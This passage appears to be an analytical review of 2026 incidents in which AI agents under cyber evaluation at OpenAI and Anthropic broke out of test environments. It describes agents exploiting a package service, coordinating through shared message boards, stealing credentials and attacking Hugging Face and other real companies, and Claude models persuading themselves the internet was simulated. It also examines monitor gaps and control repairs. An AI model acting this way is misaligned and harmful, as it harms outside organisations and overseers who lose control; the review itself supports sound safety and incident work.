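| 9 July | Control of the virtual machine around a sandbox | Sandbox isolation | Not disclosed |
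| From 9 July | A false copy of trusted software in Artifactory | Integrity of supplied software | Yes |
| 13 July | Administrator rights over the rebuilt Artifactory | Limits on user rights | Yes |
| 19 July | Control of an underlying machine | Security updates and container isolation | No, the flaw was public |
| 19 July | Administrator rights over Artifactory again | Protection of the signing key | No, agents had left the key material behind |
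| 19 July | Administrator access to a cluster, and 956 secrets | Least privilege | None disclosed; agents used stolen credentials |

The table partly supports OpenAI. The agents would not have regained internet access the way they did without the flaw they used on 8 July, and it would be unfair to expect OpenAI to have fixed a flaw that even JFrog didn't know about. JFrog fixed a set of eight flaws after the evaluations, by ToolsLib's count, which suggests that many other companies were relying on the same weak software.

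Every step that OpenAI attributes to an unknown flaw in its own environment involved Artifactory. If the agents had been unable to reach Artifactory, none of those flaws would have mattered. The blocked connection on 9 July strengthens this argument. An agent had already taken control of the machine around its sandbox, but the outbound network controls still stopped it until it turned to Artifactory.

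Agents could use the message boards without exploiting an unknown flaw. The boards let them share what they found, which made the other failures far more serious. Ordinary weaknesses, such as a missing security update and credentials that agents could steal, also contributed heavily to the failures of 19 July. OpenAI could have fixed these without predicting any zero-days.

OpenAI says it tested the sandbox, but it doesn't say whether the tests covered attacks on Artifactory, and Bhardwaj's talk was mainly about keeping an agent from taking over the machine it runs on. By 7 July, agents had already defeated the arrangement. OpenAI could not have known what the next flaw in Artifactory would be, but it had good reason to expect one.

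A safer design was probably practical for this evaluation. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that access to a package service of this kind was "entirely unnecessary". He suggested that agents request software and that people or other agents place it in a read-only location. This could be slow and expensive for training with a huge variety of tasks, but ExploitGym has a fixed set of 898, so OpenAI could have prepared most of the necessary software in advance. Some agents might then have failed for lack of an unusual tool, but slightly low scores matter much less than a break-in at another company.

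The critics therefore have the better case. The agents got through Artifactory by using the unknown flaws, but OpenAI had made Artifactory the weak point by connecting it both to the internet and to agents whose ability to attack software it was testing. OpenAI now accepts much of this criticism. It writes in the technical report that blocking direct internet access was not enough when jobs could reach and exploit shared services, and that no single control "should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

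### The "highly isolated environment"

In its first statement about the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its benchmarks ran in "a highly isolated environment". It disclosed in the same sentence that models could install packages through internally hosted software, so an expert could have spotted the weak point at once. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the environment had not given the models "direct Internet access", which was also accurate.

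The August documents describe a much less isolated environment. Agents in separate runs could reach the same package service, many had used the same credential, and the service was connected to the internet. Agents had already taken control of the service once, and OpenAI had rebuilt it about two weeks before publishing the July statement. OpenAI mentioned none of this in the statement, which it explicitly called preliminary. It may not yet have connected all the events, but it already knew about the compromise and rebuild in early July.

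The statement also made the internet seem harder to reach than it was. It said that the models had exploited the package service and then moved through the research environment until they "reached a node with Internet access". In the August account, Artifactory itself had internet access, and the agents only needed to make it send their requests. Even so, the heading above the technical report's description of this environment says that OpenAI conducted its cyber evaluations "in a secure environment".

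## How OpenAI detected the breach, responded and rebuilt

A team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Security staff found more evidence in late June and early July. The evaluations continued after the June warning and resumed two days after the July one. OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its research infrastructure and paused some of its training. Its published timeline is detailed enough to distinguish delays caused by missing alarms from delays caused by people's decisions after an alarm.

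### Warnings before the attack

Agents wrote their first known file to the package service, Artifactory, on 20 April, and their first message on 12 May. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around 26 May. OpenAI's technical report does not name this team or say whom the team told.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

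The staff may have been misled because a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce attacks, so an alert about one can look like a normal part of the test. But these agents were scanning OpenAI's research environment, and the responders already knew that Artifactory was being misused. The agents had become administrators of Artifactory the evening before, but OpenAI did not discover this until 5 July.

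That discovery followed the outage of 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. If the leaders had known, they would have had good reason to keep the evaluations off until separate runs could no longer share storage.

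### From 8 July to the alert of 19 July

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct connection on 9 July, but the company does not say whether the block alerted anyone.

Hugging Face had cut off the agents by 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

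The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

OpenAI's security team discovered the anomalous activity of 19 July "internally", as the company said in its first public statement. But OpenAI found its link to the Hugging Face breach only because agents went on to attack OpenAI's cluster. Otherwise, Hugging Face might well have made the connection first.

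OpenAI also responded more slowly than the agents acted on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 agents stole the tokens they used to read 956 secrets, and at 15:59 they took full control of an underlying machine. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The alert came early enough that a faster response could have prevented much of the damage to OpenAI's cluster.

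| Interval | Length | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message (12 May) to a team noticing (about 26 May) | About 14 days | Detection |
| Team noticing to a security incident (5 July) | About 40 days | Escalation: the leaders responsible did not know |
| Port-sweep alert (27 June) to the security incident | 8 days | Judgement: staff let the run continue |
| Renewed internet access (8 July) to the next reported alert (19 July) | 11 days | Detection |
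| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) to OpenAI finding the link (20 July) | 4 days | Investigation |
| Alert on 19 July to responders starting to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Response: OpenAI has not explained the delay |

The longest delay before the attack came after someone had already noticed the problem. The port-sweep alert came 14 days before agents first stole credentials from Hugging Face's servers. Stopping that run would have given OpenAI time to examine Artifactory properly, though it would not have guaranteed that the next run was safe.

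It is less clear whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI describes their decision as advice. It has since promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the old rules were unclear.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on how far it was at fault. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

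### The monitors that were not running

The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a conventional security tool. OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which could have read an agent's reasons for scanning the network. The monitors covered many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but none of the evaluations involved in the incident.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training because it considered them the highest risk. They can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. ExploitGym had much the same combination, since its agents had a command line and reduced safeguards and could reach a service on the internal network. By OpenAI's own criterion, it should have been a high priority for monitoring.

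OpenAI also said in its July statement that it had intentionally left off the safeguards it developed for its long-running model, because the evaluation was meant to test cyber ability. Those safeguards, which OpenAI had described a day earlier, included a monitor that could pause a session. A filter that blocks attacks would lower a model's score. But a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts a person doesn't affect the score unless that person steps in, so OpenAI could have kept one running.

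It is less clear how much of training OpenAI monitored. The message board began in training runs, and OpenAI did not say in its August accounts whether it was monitoring those runs. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internal agent monitor did not cover reinforcement learning when outside testers began their review on 21 July. If that is right and OpenAI monitored "many" training runs, as it says, it must have used a separate system for them.

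OpenAI's products also had a safeguard that the evaluation lacked. In its auto-review system, a second model checks actions that need extra permissions before they run, and can block them or ask the user. Preliminary tests on transcripts from the incident indicate that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Unlike an alarm, it can stop an action without waiting for someone on call, which helps when agents move quickly.

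### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because hundreds of agents took part over several days and many wrote openly about what they were doing, so a monitor would have had many chances to detect the activity.

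But "more than a day" is not necessarily early. Agents first extracted credentials from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If OpenAI counts from then, the page might have come as late as the early hours of 10 July. By that time the agents had been on the internet for more than two days, and they had run their own code in a Modal customer's application on the morning of 9 July. OpenAI's claim could be correct even if the page came too late for that customer.

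OpenAI also knew what it was looking for, and when it searched past training and evaluation records, it improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It does not say whether the monitors in the "more than a day" test had the same improvements. If they did, the result is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of escape. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the test either, and staff would soon ignore a monitor that paged them constantly.

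A better monitor that alerted OpenAI's staff earlier might not have prevented the breach, because they would still have had to decide to stop the run. On 27 June, two weeks before the theft from Hugging Face, they received an accurate warning and chose not to stop it.

In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat the monitor. The last three can provide better evidence than replaying the July incident, especially when the people who tune the monitor do not know the attack in advance.

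### The repairs

OpenAI began with emergency measures. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, denied all outbound connections from the affected environment and cut off access to Artifactory, which it later removed. Responders also deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it.

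The longer-term repairs were at different stages in late August. OpenAI lists them under "Changes made" in the technical report, but describes several as things it "is developing" or will do.

| Repair | Status in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for risky or untrusted code | Required since 20 July; stronger isolation under way |
| Two independent network layers around high-risk work | In place, by OpenAI's description |
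| Tighter outbound limits across all research clusters | Under way |
| Removal of Artifactory from the affected environment | Done |
| Locked-down weights for the model family behind the attack | Done; change of encryption keys under way |
| Monitoring of training and evaluations that use tools | Required for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so; wider coverage under way |
| The 30-minute rule for severe alerts | In force |
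| Automatic termination if nobody answers a page | Under way |
| Rules for escalating, stopping and restarting | Under way |
| Fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems | Planned |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Over; the largest planned run still on hold |

One of the two network layers belongs to the sandbox and the other to the wider cluster, so an agent that takes over its sandbox should still face a barrier it does not control. OpenAI also says it prevents workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. This addresses one of the failures of 19 July, when agents created public entry points to the research environment.

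To lock down a model, a company needs a complete list of its copies. OpenAI evidently lacked one, because another version turned up after the company had reported that the whole model family was shut down. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was adding stronger weight protection and encryption for Astra.

The new monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces, and pass possible problems to automated investigators that need more computing power. The investigators check the model's available reasoning and its actions for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. Because the first stage does not rely on what the model writes, it might detect a problem that is missing from the written reasoning. OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including during ordinary use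 by staff.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the presumption that applied in June. The port sweep was real, so under this rule an alert of that severity should have led to a pause even if staff thought the evaluation could safely continue. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

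But OpenAI applied the rule to its chain-of-thought monitors, and both alerts came from a conventional security tool. In August it was still developing the triggers that would bring such signals into the same process. Staff could also mislabel real attacks as "false positives" if they regard them as part of a test. A port sweep outside the practice target should count as a violation even when the agent is trying to do its assigned task.

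Some parts of the process are still slower than an agent. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on the message board 26 minutes after extracting them. An alert can take up to 30 minutes and a decision another 30, so hundreds of agents could have had the credentials before anyone paused a run. During that time, the sandboxes and network limits have to contain the agents.

By October, OpenAI's monitoring had four automated layers followed by a human response. OpenAI said it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The August requirement had started with the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol but covered only work that used tools.

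OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats sandboxes as the main safeguard during research and puts more weight on alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model. The automatic stop that 日本時事新聞 reported from this account is a useful improvement on August because nobody has to answer a page when a model reaches the internet. The 35-second limit on stopping research workloads is less important than it sounds because it starts only when someone gives the order. On 19 July, more than five hours passed before responders began stopping anything.

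OpenAI is also trying to make its models less likely to attempt a breakout. It is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken or impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This is a sensible response, because unsolved tasks caused most of the trouble in the evaluation. It reduces the number of breakout attempts, but the sandbox still has to contain any that remain.

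### The new design and OpenAI's threat model

OpenAI now designs its research clusters on the assumption that an individual "workload, service, or compute node may be compromised", including through previously unknown flaws. This assumption matches what its models can do much more closely than did the assumptions behind the old environment, where a single compromised service gave agents internet access. OpenAI also says that even if agents took over an entire cluster, there should be "minimal, if any, paths outward".

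The design protects best against the failure of a single sandbox. OpenAI's outer network controls already held when this happened on 9 July, and OpenAI has since removed Artifactory, which the agent used to get around those controls.

Some work still needs material from the internet, so OpenAI has kept a shared service for it. High-risk workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only for specific tasks. Other research may use the same service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case. As in the old arrangement, agents can reach a service that is connected to the outside at least some of the time. To limit the risk, OpenAI restricts outbound traffic to approved destinations and enforces this with separate firewalls, so taking over the service should not give access to the whole internet.

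A list of approved destinations also has limits. In May, agents used OpenAI's permitted web service to write to Hugging Face with exposed credentials. An agent may be able to do this again if the list includes a site that accepts uploads, unless the service allows only downloads. A cache containing only material OpenAI collected in advance would be safer, but OpenAI does not say how much of the work could be done with one.

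The August plan is also vague about how OpenAI will keep runs separate, although a failure of that separation allowed both message boards. OpenAI plans to limit which internal systems a sandbox can reach, train models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and escalate cases of unauthorised coordination. The plan does not promise separate storage for each run, a safeguard that would not depend on how the models behave or on someone reading an alert.

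Assuming that one component may fail is only a starting point against models that exploited at least four unknown flaws in Artifactory between 26 June and 13 July. Two independent network layers are a large improvement over a single exposed service. They match the two layers in RAND's SL3 benchmark but are fewer than the four in SL4. The comparison is rough, because RAND was counting layers around weights and all four flaws were in one complicated product, whereas a simple firewall gives an attacker much less to exploit. But OpenAI does not say whether the two layers run on different software, and if they share a flaw, they may fail together.

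Few outsiders can judge how well the new arrangements work. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July and did not evaluate the changes then in progress.

### What the repairs cost

OpenAI said on 21 July that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Immediately after the incident, it paused frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume.

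*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI described a narrower pause in reinforcement learning, which lasted two weeks and applied to its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller runs went ahead to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to the possibility that Astra had Critical cyber ability, so the incident does not account for the whole delay.

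OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a great deal between workloads. That is a substantial addition for a company short of computing power, and it gives researchers a reason to ask for exemptions.

OpenAI has not published a total for the money spent or research time lost. In August it referred only to "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Much of this came from adding controls to clusters already in heavy use. OpenAI prioritized its safety and alignment work as it moved paused workloads to the new environments.

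## Claude models in test environments left open to the internet

In the tests that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, Claude models already had an open internet connection. OpenAI's models had to exploit flaws in a package service to get one. Anthropic had told the Claude models that they had no internet access, and believed this itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the models then broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

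All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break in and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. The target in these exercises was a practice machine in a fictional scenario. Irregular, a company that tests models for several leading developers, supplied the exercises. The models ran without the filters that block attacks in Anthropic's products, but they still had their safety training.

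### The July review

Anthropic began a review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. It searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of these runs, or about one in 23,500, and in four of the six Claude attacked the same organisation. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and started contacting the three organisations.

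This rate probably understates the danger in the environments that were open to the internet. Four of the six runs came from a single scenario, and Anthropic does not say how many times it ran that scenario. The rate is more useful for explaining why nobody noticed the six runs. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but in general it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of one run in ten would have had a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of one in a hundred would have had a 6 per cent chance. The automated review would also have had to detect what had happened in the run.

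The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months before the review. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

A monitor that took an hour to raise an alarm could have prevented the harm in these runs, because each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the longest-planned attack, the model reached the internet after about 30 actions but didn't publish its malicious software until about action 1,400. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had shared stolen credentials within half an hour.

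### What the models did

Anthropic judged in July that the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious effects. Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that matched a real company's web address. After failing to find the flag where it was supposed to look, the model searched more widely, found the real company and attacked it. Anthropic reported at the time that, across the four runs, the model had taken credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Its September paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds that in the most aggressive run the model also downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account.

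Opus 4.7 recognised that the website was real. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach the site, so it carried on. When Anthropic later replayed the run and asked who had authorised the attack, the model admitted every time that it did not have permission.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of the scanners exposed its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

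Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated. It took the systems' 2026 date as evidence that they were staged, and treated the scanners that installed its package as scripted characters. It also took hundreds of actions trying to get a phone number to open an account, and looked for money to buy one. A human contestant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise.

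The third model was an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model searched for the machine, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. Beforehand, it had tested at length whether its internet access was real and wrongly concluded that it was seeing a sealed copy. When it later recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

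In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop by itself. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts, though it might have stopped later in some of the others. The original result may have been lucky, and it would be unwise to rely on the model's own judgement as a barrier.

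### The incident the first search missed

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents to find transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The agents missed a set in which it did. Anthropic found these transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. Without that outside review, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the incident.

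The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice machine unreachable, so it could no longer complete the task. It recognised this and tried to quit, but the command for ending the task failed because Anthropic's evaluation software was misconfigured. It tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it explored its surroundings, got into an outside party's machine and gained administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it had used up its allowance of text.

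Unlike Mythos 5, this model never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the outside machines as part of the exercise and raised the possibility that they were unrelated to it in only 1 per cent of its reasoning. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the others, largely because the model kept trying to stop. For security, the incident is at least as worrying, because a model trying to leave the exercise could do so only through other people's computers, and nobody was monitoring it.

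After this discovery Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as reinforcement learning environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs from agents started by other agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", though there may have been milder ones.

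This search is much better evidence than the July review, partly because it did not depend on guessing in advance which environments had been open to the internet. But it still relied on Claude to find misconduct by Claude models, on a scale no human team could check. The one-in-23,500 rate is also no longer reliable, because Anthropic now knows that the 141,006 runs used to calculate it were an incomplete set.

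### A mistaken belief or reckless behaviour

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs the test. On this account, the models behaved more or less reasonably, given that Anthropic had told them something false.

Anthropic withdrew much of this in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It now sees two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

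The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the individual results it had received from the systems it contacted, without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79 per cent of these results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged that the systems were real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it was real, but hardly less likely to continue. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

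Once the network boundary had failed, the models' safety training was the only safeguard left. The training did not stop the attacks in time, and Anthropic had weakened it in Mythos 5's case. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with exercises in accepting that some tasks are impossible, and another without them. It released the version without them, which its staff found much more usable. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake and that this probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour.

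Newer models did better in a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the setting was fake. But even after any plausible correction, a rate of one in three would be too high for a developer to leave the network open.

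### Who should have checked the connection

Anthropic attributes the open internet connection in one place to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and in another to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. A misconfiguration means that both companies wanted the environment closed and somebody set it up incorrectly, whereas a misunderstanding may mean that they had different ideas of what the environment was supposed to allow.

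Irregular's later statements point towards misconfiguration. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had fixed the problem the same day. The quick repair was good, but models had been using the open connection since at least January.

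Other developers had the same problem. OpenAI said that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let its models reach the internet during exercises it intended to be isolated. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular told the BBC an incident at Meta involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". Willison (2026) notes that Google's models broke into three companies during an Irregular test in May. A misunderstanding with one customer would not explain all of these incidents. Several of the best-resourced AI companies were relying on the same supplier to keep their tests isolated, and Anthropic did not look for problems there until OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face prompted it to.

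On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, Irregular said little beyond thanking Anthropic for its "collaboration and transparency", according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A week later, it stressed that what happened was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", as Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported. That is true, but it is a weak defense, because a sophisticated attack would have been easier to excuse.

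Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, later in August. In it, the company described measures it had taken and promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the fictional company's name matching a real one and said it normally checks for this. Irregular also defended giving models controlled internet access in some tests, arguing that real attackers use the internet and a test without it can be unrealistic.

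That argument is reasonable for tests in which everyone has agreed to the access and someone is supervising it, but it doesn't apply to these exercises, where the access was accidental. The explanation about the name is also too narrow, because it applies only to the Opus 4.7 incident. The other three Claude models did not confuse a real company with a fictional one of the same name. In all four incidents, the boundary failed because nobody had closed the internet connection.

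Security specialists sharply criticized the post. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular gave no total number of incidents and examined only the matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that the post described that match as a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, without saying which applied. He also noted that it gave no dates, named no one responsible for the repairs and offered no criteria for outsiders to check them. While its audit was still going on, Irregular said there were "no active issues".

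Irregular has promised better records of how it sets up each test, monitoring tools that can handle the volume of data, and faster information sharing with customers. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that Irregular is also creating an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Better records might help most with a misunderstanding, because both companies could check what they had agreed about network access.

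Irregular built the environment and is mainly responsible for leaving it open. But Anthropic supplied the models, removed the usual filters and said in its instructions that there was no internet access. Anyone at either company could have checked this by trying to connect to an outside address from inside the environment. Anthropic also knew more than Irregular about what the models might do with an open connection. In April it had written that configuration errors in its own sandboxes could let a model escape, and a supplier's sandboxes were at least as likely to contain such errors.

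### Whether Anthropic's own security played a part

On 31 August Anthropic wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor" in the incidents it had reported in July. It said this was because the incidents took place in a third party's environment that was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of anything.

This is correct in a narrow sense. The evaluations could not reach Anthropic's sensitive systems, and nobody got into them. Stronger protection for the model weights would have made no difference.

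But the same post contains two admissions that are hard to reconcile with a broader reading. Anthropic says that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, the correct set-up of the test environment, when it needed several, and that its hardening work had missed evaluations. Deciding which systems to protect, and how many barriers each should have, is part of a company's security. That spring, Anthropic had set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, yet it let a supplier run some of its most capable models without checking for an equivalent block. At least one of the attacks came after the hardening work had started, since the date in the research model's reasoning is June 2026.

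The January incident weakens the claim further, although the claim does not cover that incident, which Anthropic had not yet disclosed in August. The exit command that failed was part of Anthropic's own evaluation software. If it had worked, the model would probably have stopped before it attacked anyone.

Anthropic was more candid on this point in its July report. It listed checks that both companies could have made, including testing every route to the internet in advance and monitoring the logs live. It promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and added that evaluation environments increasingly need to meet the same security standard as any other system that runs its models. By that standard, Anthropic's security did contribute to the incidents.

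### The changes of August 2026

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly paused its own. Before restarting them, it built a classifier that looks for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, which makes it faster than OpenAI's 30-minute rule. It also ends the task and alerts a person.

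Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation, and is having unreleased models attack the software that separates its virtual machines so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. It searched recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. It was still fixing these misconfigurations at the end of August.

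The company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It added a similar classifier to them, modified so that training would not reward a model for evading it. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused pending human review or an improved classifier.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and in September it described them as requirements. They apply when testers use their own sandboxes, agents or test software:

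- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for using the model stay outside the sandbox.
- Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, so that testers can find weaknesses.
- Testers confirm that the task can be solved.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed, and give limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions.
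- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes outside the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

For tests that need the internet, Anthropic will work with the testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic writes that the network configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins" without saying by whom. In the incidents, each company could assume that the other had checked. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers, and the simplest way to do this would be to repeat the connection test itself.

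### Which change would have stopped which incident

| Incident | Connection closed and verified | Limits given as orders | Task checked for a solution | Live monitor that can end the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Yes | Not tested | No | Probably |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | Uncertain | Unclear | Yes, if it judges actions as well as reasoning |
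| Research model | Yes | Uncertain | No | Yes |

Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents. Stronger isolation protects against the kind of escape that OpenAI suffered, but it would not have prevented any of these, because the models left through a connection that was already open. Keeping the model's keys outside the sandbox would not have helped either. Pausing training environments would have had no effect because the incidents happened during evaluations.

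Clearer limits would have worked best on Opus 4.7, whose behaviour depended more on whether it had permission than on whether its target was real. In replays, Anthropic added a notice to the target's output saying that access was not permitted, and the share of replays in which the model took action against the site fell from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 also followed a reminder about scope 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely, so an instruction at the start of a run with nearly 2,000 actions may lose its effect. It might still keep the model from starting in the wrong direction, but the replays did not test this.

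A reliable way to quit would have been more useful than checking beforehand that each task was solvable. All four models turned to outside systems after getting stuck or, in Mythos 5's case, while pursuing a plan that needed a public registry. But the two exercises that became impossible did so partway through, so both could have passed a check. The early Opus 4.6 disabled its own target, and the research model's target shut down on a timer. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task in every replay within four steps of finding its target gone.

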